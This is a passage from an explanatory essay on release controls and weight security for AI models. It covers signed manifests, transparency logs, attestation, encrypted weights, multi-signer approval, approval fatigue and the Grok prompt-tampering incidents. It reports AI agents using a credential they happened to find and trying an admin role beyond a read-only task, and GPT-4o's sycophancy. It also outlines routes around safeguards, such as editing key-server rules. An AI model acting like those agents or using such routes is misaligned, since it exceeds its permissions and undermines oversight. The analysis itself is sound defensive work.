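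Calder's chain might run from a checkpoint to a fine-tuned model, then to a compressed version and its evaluation. If someone skipped the evaluation or ran it on different weights, a server that checked the whole chain would detect a missing or mismatched record.

In preliminary tests, Atlas added less than 8% to training time. Spoczynski and colleagues tested it only on fine-tuning small models. The largest had about two billion parameters, and C-4's files are roughly two hundred times its size. They left training across many machines to future work, and GPU support was still limited. The 8% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much time recording C-4's history would add to its training.

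Atlas also assumes that the people who run the log and check the records are honest. If Calder's own staff did both, they could accept a false record, and outside witnesses would detect only later attempts to change it.

### What a published hash discloses

A log this detailed could expose a lot about a model Calder hasn't announced. Even an ordinary Rekor entry shows the date and the signer's login identity, which might be an employee's email address. Rivals could count the entries to estimate how often Calder updates its models. Sigsum's entries contain only a hash, a signature and a hash of the signer's public key. If Calder gave that public key only to its own servers, outsiders couldn't easily tell which entries were Calder's.

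Outsiders can learn almost nothing about C-4's weights from its hash. The hash is 256 bits long, while the model's files contain about seven trillion bits, so nobody can reconstruct the files from the hash. But someone who already has a copy of the files can hash it and confirm that it is the model in the log. An investigator could check the files that Calder handed over this way, and a thief could convince a buyer that stolen files were genuine.

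Publishing a separate hash for each file would disclose more. If Calder's next model used the same tokenizer as C-4, the tokenizer file would have the same hash in both entries, and anyone could see that the two models shared it. Publishing only the root hash of the manifest would avoid this.

Short texts need more care because people can guess them. An outsider who suspects that C-4 has a particular system prompt can hash that text and look for a match. For an approval record that contains only the word "approved" or "rejected", two guesses are enough. Calder can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it. The result is called a commitment. Calder can later reveal the text and the number, and anyone can check that they produce the hash in the log. Syta and colleagues describe timestamping services that use commitments in this way, for example so that a designer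 can later prove that a design existed on a certain date.

Calder could also keep all the entries private and publish only the tree head. Witnesses could still check that the log was append-only, because a consistency proof consists of hashes. They would learn the number of entries but not their contents. But the public couldn't look for unauthorized releases, so Calder would have to give someone else access. CHAINIAC is a precedent for this, since it lets a company show its source code only to outside verifiers who have signed non-disclosure agreements. Some companies disclose far more than hashes. Apple publishes a log of the software on its AI servers, and xAI has published its system prompts.

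### A flaw in the checking software

Logs and timestamps are useful only if the software that checks them works. To check a keyless signature, the software needs evidence of when the signer made it, which can be a Rekor entry or a signed timestamp from a separate service. On 3 December 2026, Chainguard published details of a Sigstore flaw that let someone with one stolen login token keep signing after the certificate had expired.

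The flaw arose partly because Sigstore accepted a type of invalid public key that didn't tie a signature to one particular file. Its software also accepted a timestamp on the signature as proof of when the signer had used the key. Together, these weaknesses let an attacker make new signatures indefinitely, each appearing to date from the certificate's original ten minutes.

Chainguard used AI models that test running software to find the flaw, and its engineers reviewed the finding before reporting it. The same-day fix covered the Go, Rust and Python versions of Sigstore's software, and the public advisory followed eleven days later. Chainguard says neither weakness was a vulnerability by itself, so tools that examine one program at a time would have missed the flaw.

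An attacker wouldn't have needed to steal a long-lived key or tamper with Rekor. Checking signatures with two different programs might not have helped, because the programs in all three languages needed fixes. Requiring a Rekor entry for every file probably would have helped, because anyone monitoring the log could have seen the forged signatures.

The maintainers' quick response protects only machines that install the new version. Calder would have to update every server that can run C-4, including test machines, and confirm that none still used the old software.

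## Checking the signature before a model runs

Signatures on C-4 matter only if something checks them. *Kube Policies BinauthZ*, from the payments company Block, explains that Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, will by default fetch and run a program without checking who signed it. Block wrote an add-on that checks signatures before a program can start.

Calder can add checks in several places. The system that assigns work to servers can refuse to start an unapproved model. Servers can check their own software as they boot, GPUs can reject unsigned programs, and users' devices can refuse to send requests to servers they can't verify. An administrator who gets around one check may still face another.

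### Google's check before deployment

The best-documented check of this kind covers ordinary software rather than model weights. Google runs Search, Maps and YouTube on Borg, an internal system that decides which machines run which programs. Google launches more than four billion containers a week, each holding a program and what it needs to run (Lees and Chuvakin, *How Google Does It*, 2025). A check called Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) compares each program with a policy before Borg starts it. Google (2019) presented BAB as protection against employees who misuse their access and outsiders who take over an employee's account.

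Every service on Borg has its own policy. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* lists three default requirements:

- Google can trace the program to readable source code, which it keeps for at least 18 months.
- The source code comes from an approved place in the company's repository, which generally means that a second engineer has reviewed it.
- The configuration, including any options that the program receives at launch, has gone through the same review.

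Google's build system signs a record of the source code, the build settings and the hash of the finished program, so that the program can be traced. The build system runs in a locked-down environment, so the engineers who request a build can't tamper with it.

When an engineer asks to launch a program, Borg's central controller checks with BAB first. If the program meets the policy, the controller gives it a cryptographic credential, which the program uses to prove its identity to other services. If the program doesn't meet the policy, Borg won't start it, even if the engineer has permission to deploy.

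The credential may be the part most worth copying. If models at Calder needed a credential to receive users' requests, an engineer could still bypass the deployment system and start an unapproved model by hand, but that model would receive no requests from users.

Changing a policy also requires a review. One reviewer is a weaker safeguard than Calder's quorum, so changes to the gate's own rules should require approval from the root signers.

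Programs can keep running long after they pass the check. At least once a day, BAB compares running programs with the current policies. If a program no longer complies, BAB alerts the responsible team but doesn't shut the program down. Without a similar recurring check, C-4 could go on answering requests for months after the signers withdrew their approval.

In an emergency, an engineer can override BAB by setting a flag and giving a written reason. BAB logs the reason with a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies Google's central security team and the team that owns the service. Google doesn't mention a second approver, so it seems to rely on this record to deter misuse.

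That is a sensible choice for a search engine, where an outage probably does more harm than an unreviewed fix. Google also needs a way to deploy software if BAB breaks. But an override like this would let one engineer deploy C-4 even if it could help people make weapons, and the alert might arrive after the model had started answering questions. Calder could limit the emergency route to its pre-approved fallback version, so that one person could restore service but couldn't introduce a new model.

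BAB also has exceptions. Services that don't handle sensitive data can have looser policies or none. Google uses other controls for the iterative development of machine-learning code, where a human review before every run isn't practical. That exception would cover much of the daily work at an AI company. Calder's researchers might try dozens of checkpoints a week, and if each one needed three executives' signatures, someone would soon create a bypass. A more practical policy would let researchers run unapproved checkpoints on a few isolated machines that can't reach users, and require signatures everywhere else.

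Google at first only monitored for violations, without blocking anything. Lees and Chuvakin say the operations team ended up spending more time fixing problems than preventing them. For new projects, Google now usually enforces the rules almost immediately, after a short trial to check that they work.

AI developers can add such a check to infrastructure they already have. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* reports that OpenAI's research clusters run on Kubernetes with admission policies, which are rules about what the system may start. A release gate could use the same mechanism.

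### Proving what a server is running

An administrator who fully controls one of Calder's servers could replace the program that checks signatures with one that accepts everything. To prevent this, the hardware has to check the software from the moment the server powers up.

One method is secure boot, in which each piece of startup software checks the signature on the next piece before running it. The hardware does the first check, using a public key that the manufacturer built in. If any signature is wrong, the server doesn't start.

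Another method, measured boot, keeps a record that other machines can examine. Each piece of software hashes the next one before running it, and a security chip such as a TPM mixes the hash into a running total. In the toy arithmetic from the eight-entry log, the chip starts at 0, and for each new hash it multiplies the total by 3, adds the hash and keeps the last two digits.

| Software that starts | Its hash | Running total |
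|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 14 | 14 |
| Operating system | 52 | 94 |
| Model loader | 31 | 13 |

If someone had installed an altered operating system with the hash 53, the total would have ended at 16. Software can add to the total but can't set it to a chosen value, and the firmware records the operating system's hash before the operating system runs. The altered version therefore can't remove the evidence that it started.

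Remote attestation lets another machine check this total. Calder's deployment system sends the server a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the total, using a key that never leaves the chip. The deployment system then checks the signature and that the total is 13. Including the random number prevents the server from reusing a report made before someone tampered with the server.

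Attestation shows which software started, but not whether that software works properly. A loader with a serious bug would still produce a total of 13 every time. Someone also has to decide which totals go on the accepted list, which changes with every legitimate update. Anyone who can edit that list can get a tampered server accepted, so Calder should protect it as carefully as the signers' public keys.

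### Encrypted weights and the key server

Calder can also make the weights unreadable on any machine that fails attestation. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) proposed keeping weights encrypted until they reach a GPU, so that only GPUs belonging to authorized parties could decrypt them. Such protections for GPUs were just coming onto the market. OpenAI called the technology nascent and warned that the equivalent features in ordinary processors had already had vulnerabilities.

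A year later, Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) described such a system in detail. Pattern Labs is a security company that now publishes as Irregular. The design depends on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose memory even the operating system can't read. For C-4, it would work like this:

1. Calder encrypts the weights and puts them in ordinary cloud storage. It keeps the decryption key on a separate key server.
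2. A small program called a loader starts inside the protected environment and fetches the encrypted weights.
3. The environment creates a temporary key pair. It sends the key server the temporary public key and a signed attestation of the software it is running.
4. The key server compares the attestation with its list of approved software. If they match, it encrypts the decryption key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
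5. The loader decrypts the weights and starts the model.

A server with a modified loader never gets the key. This protection is stronger than BAB's, because an administrator who disables every check on a server still can't run C-4 there without the key.

By itself, though, this design only controls which machines can run a model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic intend the loader to work with many models, so if someone encrypted an untested checkpoint for it, it would load that checkpoint just as it would load C-4. Calder could give each model its own key and have the key server withhold that key until three signers had approved the model's manifest. The loader would then compare the decrypted files with the manifest before starting the model.

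Calder would also have to find any unencrypted copies, since those would run on any suitable machine without the loader. Training normally leaves such copies behind. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying them as soon as the encrypted version is ready. For the most dangerous models, they suggest the alternative of training inside a protected environment, so that even the developer never has direct access to the weights.

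The key server becomes an obvious target. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone who can edit its rules can decrypt the weights. In their example, an attacker takes over an administrator's account with the cloud provider that hosts the key server, changes one rule and gets access to the key. A developer can avoid this by running its own key server, but building a secure one is difficult. A developer can also keep the server offline except when a machine needs to load a model.

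If engineers discover a flaw in a loader and replace it, the key server has to stop accepting the old version. Otherwise, an intruder could run the old loader to get at the weights. Calder can prevent this with version numbers, as it can for old models.

Anthropic described its plans in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*. Not all AI chips fully supported these protections, so Anthropic was working on a small trusted loader that ran in its own virtual machine and passed work to the chips. The loader would accept only programs signed by a build server, which would ensure that several engineers had reviewed the code. Anthropic still relied on its cloud providers for physical security and some of the isolation between programs. It said the work was at an early stage and that it might later require a safety classifier's signature before the model could run, which would add an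 automatic check but no human approval.

These designs could matter most when a developer's models run in someone else's building. OpenAI has said that nobody will get access to its model weights at its data centres in partner countries without its direct approval. A key server under the developer's control would make it hard for the local operator to get access without that approval.

### Enclaves where only signed code runs

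The SL5 Standard would extend the check to the individual programs that run on each GPU. Thiergart and colleagues divide a developer's secure network into two parts. Machines that hold the weights of the most sensitive models sit in weight enclaves, where staff must test and sign code before it runs and nobody may write and run code interactively. Researchers and AI systems can run less thoroughly reviewed experiments in the other part, on confined machines without direct access to those weights.

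This division lets most experiments stay quick, which deals with the problem behind Google's machine-learning exception. But people who study a model's internal workings need direct access to its weights, so they would have to get every new script tested and signed. That could slow safety research considerably.

Each enclave also has a physical limit on how fast data can leave, which can slow a thief who has got past every signature check. If Calder set the limit at 100 kilobytes a second, copying out C-4's 900 gigabytes would take about 104 days, while a written answer of a few kilobytes would leave in a fraction of a second. A limit that low could suit internal research but not a service with millions of users. The standard lets each developer choose its own limit.

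GPUs inside the enclave must reject unsigned code even when an intruder controls the server that sends it. This rule covers the GPU's firmware and the small programs that carry out single operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers.

Even if each program is signed separately, an intruder might combine approved operations in an unapproved way to leak the weights. Thiergart and colleagues describe two possible remedies. In the first, a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC, the chip's firmware checks the sequence of operations. In the second, developers restrict the GPU to larger programs that combine many operations, after verifying that these programs can't leak data alone or together. This approach doesn't depend on the chipmaker but creates more work for the developer.

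Current chips don't meet the standard. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on a protected environment in the main processor to isolate their memory and verify code, but Thiergart and colleagues want the GPU to do both itself. Existing products also lack protection against harmful combinations of approved operations. People with physical access to trusted hardware may be able to defeat it, and chipmakers generally don't promise to stop such attacks. Because new security features take years to develop, the standard recommends that AI companies involve chipmakers early. Under the standard, companies should also test a sample of the chips they buy, including whether the chips reject unsigned firmware.

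A simpler gap for release control is that the standard's signing rule covers code but not weights, which are data. An enclave could follow the rule and still use a properly signed loader to run a checkpoint that nobody had approved. Calder would have to add a rule that the loader accepts only weights with a valid manifest and three signatures.

### Phones that refuse unlisted servers

Apple has users' devices do part of the checking. When an AI request is too demanding for an iPhone or other Apple device, the device sends it to servers in a system described in Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*. Apple publishes measurements of all the code on these servers in a public, append-only log. Before sending a request, the device checks the servers' attestations and encrypts the request so that only servers running software listed in the log can read it.

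Apple's servers run only code on a list that Apple has signed, and nobody can add to the list while a server is running. The model files have the same protection against alteration as the operating system. Apple also left out the remote login tools that administrators normally use to repair servers. Google lets an engineer override its check during an outage, but Apple gave up that option so that its own staff couldn't reach users' data.

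A phone can't check whether a release is safe or who at Apple approved it. If Apple listed harmful software, phones would send requests to it. The log makes it hard for Apple to use such software secretly, and outside researchers can inspect what Apple runs. But Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software, so a bad release could be in use for weeks before researchers could examine it. Calder could go further by also logging its signers' approvals and having its app check for them.

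Apple also limits what an intruder could gain from one compromised server. Each device encrypts its request for only a small group of servers, and the system that picks the group doesn't know who the user is. The intruder would see only a small share of requests and couldn't target a particular user. Weights are harder to protect this way, because every group of servers that runs C-4 needs a complete copy, so an intruder could steal all the weights from any one group.

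In June 2026, Apple began extending the system to Google's data centres, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) lists three layers of protection, in NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, Intel's main processors and Google's Titan security chip. The technology that OpenAI called nascent in 2024 was therefore ready for a large consumer service two years later, even though Blackwell falls short of the SL5 Standard.

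Apple makes both the phones and the software on the servers, an advantage most AI companies lack. Many of Calder's users would reach C-4 through a web browser, and Apple pointed out in 2024 that browsers had no widely deployed way to confirm what software a server was running. The method is more practical for business customers who can install Calder's own checking software. Cohere, an AI developer, already offers an encrypted service whose design, according to its *Security Model*, protects requests even from the operator of the underlying computers. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a forum post, gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private services of this general kind by mid-2027.

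### Changes outside the signed weights

Besides the system prompt, several other things can change how C-4 behaves without altering its weight files.

| What changes | Example at Calder | What else the gate would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Someone deletes an instruction to refuse certain requests | The hash of the prompt |
| Adapter | A small extra file adjusts the weights as the model runs | The hash of the adapter, and whether the signers approved it for use with C-4 |
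| Filter | Someone turns off the program that blocks questions about weapons | Whether the approved filter is running, and with which settings |
| Routing | Someone sends public requests to a model approved only for internal tests | The audience named in the approval |

Adapters customize a model by adding a relatively small set of numbers. Suppose one of C-4's tables of weights has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million numbers. An adapter can store two thin tables, 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192, which the server multiplies together before adding the result to the original table. The thin tables hold about 262,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many, but they can change every entry in the large one. If the gate checks only C-4's own files, it won't detect the adapter.

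Signing the adapter separately helps only a little, because a harmless adapter and a well-tested model may behave badly together. As with compressed copies, the evaluators have to test the version that people will use. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* notes that some services combine models, adapters and prompt templates as they run, and that current attestation systems can't cover the whole combination while checking each part efficiently.

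Filters are also difficult to cover with a signature, because they can vary between customers and may need to change quickly. In 2025, Anthropic used separate AI models to monitor the inputs and outputs of Claude Opus 4 and block help with biological weapons. Vetted customers could get exemptions from some of this blocking, so the same weights could run with different safeguards for different customers. When someone found a new way around the filters, Anthropic aimed to strengthen them within days to weeks. Requiring three executives to sign every change could delay urgent safety fixes.

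Software can't easily determine whether an edit strengthens or weakens a filter. As with prompt edits, two members of the safety team could approve updates to a filter, while turning a filter off or exempting a customer from it would require the full quorum. A careless or dishonest update could still weaken the filter, but one person couldn't make it alone.

The signed manifest can cover filter settings and routing rules as well as the prompt, much as Google reviews launch settings along with code. Some choices, such as which server answers a request or which customer's adapter it loads, happen too quickly for anyone to sign each one. The signers could instead approve limits on those choices, such as a list of adapters that may run with C-4 and a list of models that may answer the public.

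### Stolen and public weights

A release gate works only on machines whose software Calder can control. A thief with an unencrypted copy of C-4 could run it on software with no signature check, no filter and no system prompt. Anthropic gives this as a main reason for protecting its weights, since someone running a stolen model could question it for as long as they liked without monitoring.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief could also keep an encrypted copy in case someone later breaks the encryption or gets into the key server. Changing the key on the server wouldn't help, because the old key would still open the stolen copy.

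If Calder publishes C-4's weights, the last useful check is on the system that uploads the files. A mistaken upload can't be undone, so Calder might require all five signers instead of three. Checking the downloaded copies would require building the check into the chips that other people use to run them, which Calder can't do without the help of chipmakers and probably governments.

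## Whether a signature shows that a person decided

Three valid signatures on C-4 prove that somebody used three of the five signers' keys. An investigator will usually want to know whether three people considered the release and chose it. For that, four more things have to be true of each signer:

- She was present. If a script on her laptop can use her key, it can sign while she is asleep.
- She saw what she was signing. Her screen may show the hash of the tested model while her key signs a different one.
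- She understood it. She may think she is approving C-4 for Calder's own staff when the statement says it is for the public.
- She could refuse. If Calder has already announced the launch date, saying no may cost her a great deal.

Hardware helps most with the first condition. Many security keys sign only after someone touches them, and some also require a PIN or a fingerprint. The other three conditions depend on screens, documents and the signer's position in the company.

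### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole $1.46 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit during a routine transfer out of an offline wallet. The transfer needed several people's approval. News reports called it the largest cryptocurrency theft ever. According to *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* in Communications of the ACM, the FBI blamed the Lazarus Group, which works for the North Korean government.

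The signers used a web page run by Safe, the maker of the wallet software. The page showed the transfer they expected, but their hardware devices received a different transaction, which replaced the wallet's program with one the thieves controlled. After that, the thieves didn't need anyone's signature. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. According to the security company CertiK, he said he had checked the page's web address but not the transaction data on his device.

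The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reports the investigation firm Sygnia's interim finding that the thieves had apparently taken over a Safe developer's computer and used it to plant a script aimed at Bybit. *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025) says the script disappeared from Safe's storage two minutes after the theft, but copies of the altered page remained in the signers' browsers. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) confirmed that the attack came through a developer's machine, and said outside researchers had found no flaw in the wallet's source code. The signatures were genuine, and the thieves didn't need to steal any signing keys.

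Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) appeared before these findings and assumed that the thieves had broken into the signers' own devices. Its proposed remedies are still useful:

- A separate computer works out the transaction's hash, and the signers compare it, character by character, with the one on their hardware device.
- Signers use computers reserved for signing, on systems kept apart from the rest of the company.
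- The wallet refuses any transaction that could replace its own program.
- A time lock delays large transfers, so that staff have time to react.

The first remedy would probably have exposed the switch, because the thieves would also have had to deceive a second, unrelated program. Reserved computers alone would not have helped, since they would have loaded the same altered page. The third remedy resembles The Update Framework's separation of roles, which would keep deceived release signers from handing over Calder's whole system.

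Communications of the ACM also mentions hardware security modules and passwordless logins as stronger forms of approval. These protect keys and accounts, which the thieves did not need to attack.

### Reading a hash

Trail of Bits points out that hardware wallets don't show the full meaning of what they sign, so people often approve transactions they can't read, which is called blind signing. The alternative is clear signing, in which people can check all the details before they approve. The law firm Mishcon de Reya lists it among the measures that experts suggested after the theft.

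Clear signing suits payments because a payment has an amount and a recipient. Someone who meant to send 400 coins to a supplier will probably notice a request to send 400,000 to a stranger. C-4's root hash is 64 characters of apparently random text, so a signer can't tell by looking at it whether it is the right hash or what the model can do. The signer can only compare it with another copy.

The comparison is useful if the second copy reached her by a different route, such as in a printout of the evaluators' report. She should check all 64 characters, because it is much easier to find a different file that matches only the first and last few.

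Calder could make the rest of the approval readable by having people sign a short statement that includes the root hash and terms such as "Release C-4 to paying customers until 1 June, with system prompt 12". If the device displays the same text that it signs, signers have a chance to notice if a false web page has changed the wording. The release gate would check the statement as well as the files.

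Even a clear statement leaves out the most important information, which is whether C-4 is safe enough for those customers. For that, the signer has to rely on an evaluation report that may be a hundred pages long and trust the people who wrote it.

### Three approvals and $900 million

People can also approve the wrong thing when nobody is deceiving them. In August 2020, Citibank was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to pass on about $7.8 million in interest to the lenders. By mistake, it also sent them almost $900 million of its own money (trial judge Furman, 2021, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*). Three people had reviewed and approved the payment, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2022).

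Citibank's software made it easiest to enter the payment as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan and redirect the principal to an internal account. Redirecting the principal required changing three settings, but the staff changed only one, and all three reviewers believed that was enough. A fourth reviewer with the same training might well have approved the payment too.

The payment's authenticity also made the mistake more convincing. The sums matched to the penny what Revlon owed, so lenders took them for an early repayment, and some kept more than $500 million. Furman ruled in their favour in February 2021, reasoning that it would have been "borderline irrational" to suspect a bank so sophisticated of such an error. But Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) counts five publicly reported mistaken transfers since 2014, each of hundreds of millions of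 dollars. An appeals court reversed the ruling in September 2022, partly because Revlon's debt was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, which should have made the lenders ask questions.

If Calder published the wrong checkpoint with valid signatures, most of its customers would probably assume the release was intentional, just as the lenders assumed Citibank's payment was. Unlike Citibank, which could sue for its money, Calder could not get every copy of the model back through the courts.

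### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a different kind of failure, in which the company released the model it meant to release. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the new version could fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

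The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers as a training signal. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

| Evidence before launch | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good results |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
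| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some said the model "felt" slightly off |
| A specific test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its release process |

OpenAI weighed good metrics against a few testers' unease and launched the update, a decision it now calls wrong. Its account uses "we" throughout and doesn't name who approved the update, so outsiders can't tell whether those testers had a vote. A signed release record would at least have let an investigator find out.

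By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At Calder, both steps would count as releases. Requiring three new signatures on a Sunday night might have kept the worse model in service longer, which is another reason to approve a fallback version in advance.

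A release gate would have let the original update through, because the company had authorized it. It is less clear what rule would have stopped it. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over concerns about behaviour, even when the measurements look good. But it doesn't say how often its testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. If that happens often, applying this commitment strictly would delay many harmless releases.

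OpenAI had also expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it didn't announce it in advance. If a company lets a smaller group approve minor changes, as Calder might for its system prompt, whoever decides which changes are minor could make the same mistake.

### Pipelines, AI reviewers and agents

Many signatures on models involve no human decision. NVIDIA, for example, built signing into its publishing pipeline, according to CoSAI. A pipeline's signature can show only where a model came from, so Calder should give its pipeline a separate key and have the gate require the executives' signatures as well.

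Code review is also becoming partly automatic. In May 2025, Anthropic said it was using its Claude model to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files, where it sped up checks of small updates to work that someone had already approved. The developer's signature on such a change identifies a person, but a model may have read the change more closely than any person did. Using a model this way for routine edits probably makes good use of reviewers' limited time.

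Release decisions need more care because busy signers may rely on an AI model's summary of C-4's hundred-page evaluation report instead of reading the report itself. Calder could have the evaluators check and sign the summary too, and it should avoid using C-4 to summarize the model's own test results.

AI agents carry out tasks using a person's accounts and files, so it can be unclear whether the person or the agent used a key. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that uses a login credential it happened to find, just to finish its task. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing records. The agent tried to use a role with full administrative control, and an automated check blocked it.

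Suppose one of Calder's signers keeps her key in a file on her laptop and has an agent working there. If the agent ran into an error because a release lacked a signature, it might sign the release with her key. Keeping the key on a device that requires a touch for each signature prevents this, as long as she doesn't touch it out of habit whenever it blinks.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic calls it "approval fatigue" when people get so many requests that they stop paying close attention. Claude Code, its programming agent, can ask users for permission before it runs a command. Users were accepting 93% of these requests when Anthropic first described its automated alternative, and 97% by August 2026. Those rates alone are weak evidence of inattention, since most of the commands were probably harmless.

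In an experiment, a research company hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks with Claude Code. At some point in each session, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more permission requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

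Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with the automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers might also have been more careful if they had been protecting their own projects. The steep fall during a session is more worrying for Calder because it suggests that the same person reads less closely the more requests they receive.

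A quorum is surprisingly weak against inattention. Suppose all five of Calder's signers receive a bad release, and each has an independent 13.6% chance of spotting the problem. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the release goes ahead unless at least three of them refuse, and the chance of that is

10 × 0.136³ × 0.864² + 5 × 0.136⁴ × 0.864 + 0.136⁵ ≈ 0.02, or 2%.

A single signer would have stopped the release 13.6% of the time. Calder chose a 3-of-5 quorum partly so that two absent signers couldn't hold up a release, but the rule treats two signers who object the same as two who are absent. If any objection paused the release until the other signers had read it and replied, the chance of catching the problem would rise to 1 − 0.864⁵, or about 52%.

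Executives who review one release a month should be much better at catching mistakes than testers clicking through commands. But if each signer is more likely to miss a problem than to spot it, a 3-of-5 quorum catches fewer mistakes than a single signer. The pause works better than either at any level of attention, though it lets one stubborn person delay a launch.

Claude Code users are more critical of plans than of single commands, rejecting 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than danger, but people seem to engage more with requests that are easy to read and infrequent. When requests come too often, people tend to switch them off, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks disabled.

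Calder should therefore save its full quorum for a few important releases. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, and releasing a new model is surely one.

### Tying the approval to the evidence

Companies can design approvals to carry more information. Calder could use the signed claims that CoSAI describes to connect its evaluation to its release decision:

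1. The evaluators sign a report that contains the root hash of the files they tested, the tests they ran, the scores, and any doubts the testers had.
2. The executives sign a release statement that contains the root hash of the model and the hash of that report.
3. The release gate checks that both documents refer to the same model, that the report covers every required test, and that the scores are within Calder's limits. It then counts the executives' signatures.

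Besides blocking untested models, this design would stop the executives from claiming later that they had approved a different report. But it would not have blocked the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and so no failing score to record. Recording the testers' doubts would have ensured that they were shown to whoever signed. Since OpenAI knew about the doubts and launched anyway, it might have made the same choice.

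Signers are less likely to all make the same mistake if they have separate roles. At Citibank, three people reviewed the same payment and all misunderstood the same settings. Calder could give each signer a separate question. The head of security might compare the hashes, the head of legal affairs might check the audience, and the head of safety might read the evaluation. But if any three of the five signers are enough, a question can go unanswered when the person responsible is away. Calder would have to name a deputy for each question or have the gate require certain signatures.

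Waiting periods are useful if someone checks the release in the meantime. Citibank noticed its error within a day, so holding the payment overnight might have spared it two years in court. At Calder, a second team could hash the files again during a 24-hour wait, and any signer could withdraw her approval. Signers might also find it easier to refuse, because withdrawing alone the next morning takes less nerve than objecting in a meeting full of people who want to launch.

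Delaying the GPT-4o update without giving it to users would have done little to reveal its faults, which became clear only when many people were using it. OpenAI has said it will sometimes run an opt-in trial before launch to get direct feedback from users. This could help, but users in its earlier small trial liked the sycophantic model, so the company will have to consider more than whether users are pleased.

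Calder can also measure how carefully its signers read. As in the experiment with dangerous commands, it could use a system that can't deploy anything to send them a release whose hash doesn't match the one in the evaluation report, then count how many sign. An outside auditor could use the results to judge how much weight the company's approvals deserve. The drills should be rare, since each one gives signers another request to review.

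## Insiders at AI companies

Careful signers can't protect a live model if a colleague changes it without asking them. This happened twice in 2025 with Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, runs on the social network X.

### Two changes to Grok's prompt

In February 2025, users found a new instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had thought the change would help and made it without asking anyone. Babuschkin said that Musk wasn't involved and that xAI removed the instruction as soon as people pointed it out. He argued that the system was working as it should because users could read Grok's prompt.

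Less than three months later, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone again changed Grok's prompt, this time directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about unrelated subjects. xAI said in a statement reproduced by VentureBeat that the change broke company policy and that whoever made it had circumvented the usual code review. xAI had by then reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

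xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and to add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review. It also promised a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It didn't name the person responsible or explain how they got past the review. Grok told users that a rogue employee had done it, but a chatbot's answer is no evidence of what its maker's investigation found.

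Nobody changed Grok's weights in either incident, so a release gate that checked only weights would have missed both. A gate that also checked the prompt would probably have stopped the February change, because one employee acted alone. The May case is harder to judge. A gate could have rejected the change if someone edited the live prompt directly, but might have let it through if someone misused the authority to approve changes.

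Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) describes a failure that began on 7 July, when xAI updated some code that Grok depended on. The update brought back old instructions about how to interpret users' posts. It stayed live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily switched the chatbot off, a long time for a company that had promised round-the-clock monitoring two months earlier. xAI called the update faulty, not unauthorized, so the incident is poor evidence on whether the new review checks worked.

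The July failure also showed a limit of publishing prompts, because the harmful instructions came from old code. To catch this at Calder, the gate would have to check both the prompt file that staff had approved and the full set of standing instructions just before they reached C-4.

xAI did keep publishing. Willison (2025) quotes its announcement on 15 July that it had adjusted the prompts for its newest model, Grok 4, and posted the details on GitHub. But a published copy doesn't prove that the servers are using the same text. Users would need something like the attestation that Apple's phones check before they send a request.

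### Sorting insiders by what they can do

An employee who can edit a prompt and an executive who can dismiss a signer are both insiders, but very different controls apply to them.

| Insider | What they might do at Calder | Published control | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
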